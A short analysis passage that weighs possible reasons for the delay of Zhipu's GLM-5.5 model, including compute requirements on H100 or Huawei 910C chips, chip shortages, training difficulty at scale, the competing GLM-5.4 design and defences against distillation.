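GLM-5.5's size could explain a delay by itself. If it has the same proportion of active parameters as GLM-5 and is trained on the same amount of text, pre-training takes four times as much computation. Finishing in three months would take about 9,000 H100s, or 15,000 of Huawei's 910C chips if each runs at 60% of an H100's speed. Zhipu needs its Chinese chips to serve customers, and in February it was appealing for help with a shortage of computing power, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. Training on so many chips is also harder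 than inference, because the chips have to work together for months and a fault in a few can interrupt the whole run.

Zhipu was also working on GLM-5.4, and says that model's new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Zhipu has less reason to rush GLM-5.5, which would cost more to run.

Knowing which stage of training is behind schedule would help to separate these explanations. If the base model is finished and the delay is in getting good examples of reasoning, that would point to the defences against distillation, while an unfinished base model would point to chips or the difficulty of training at that size. The source said only that training wasn't complete, which could mean either.
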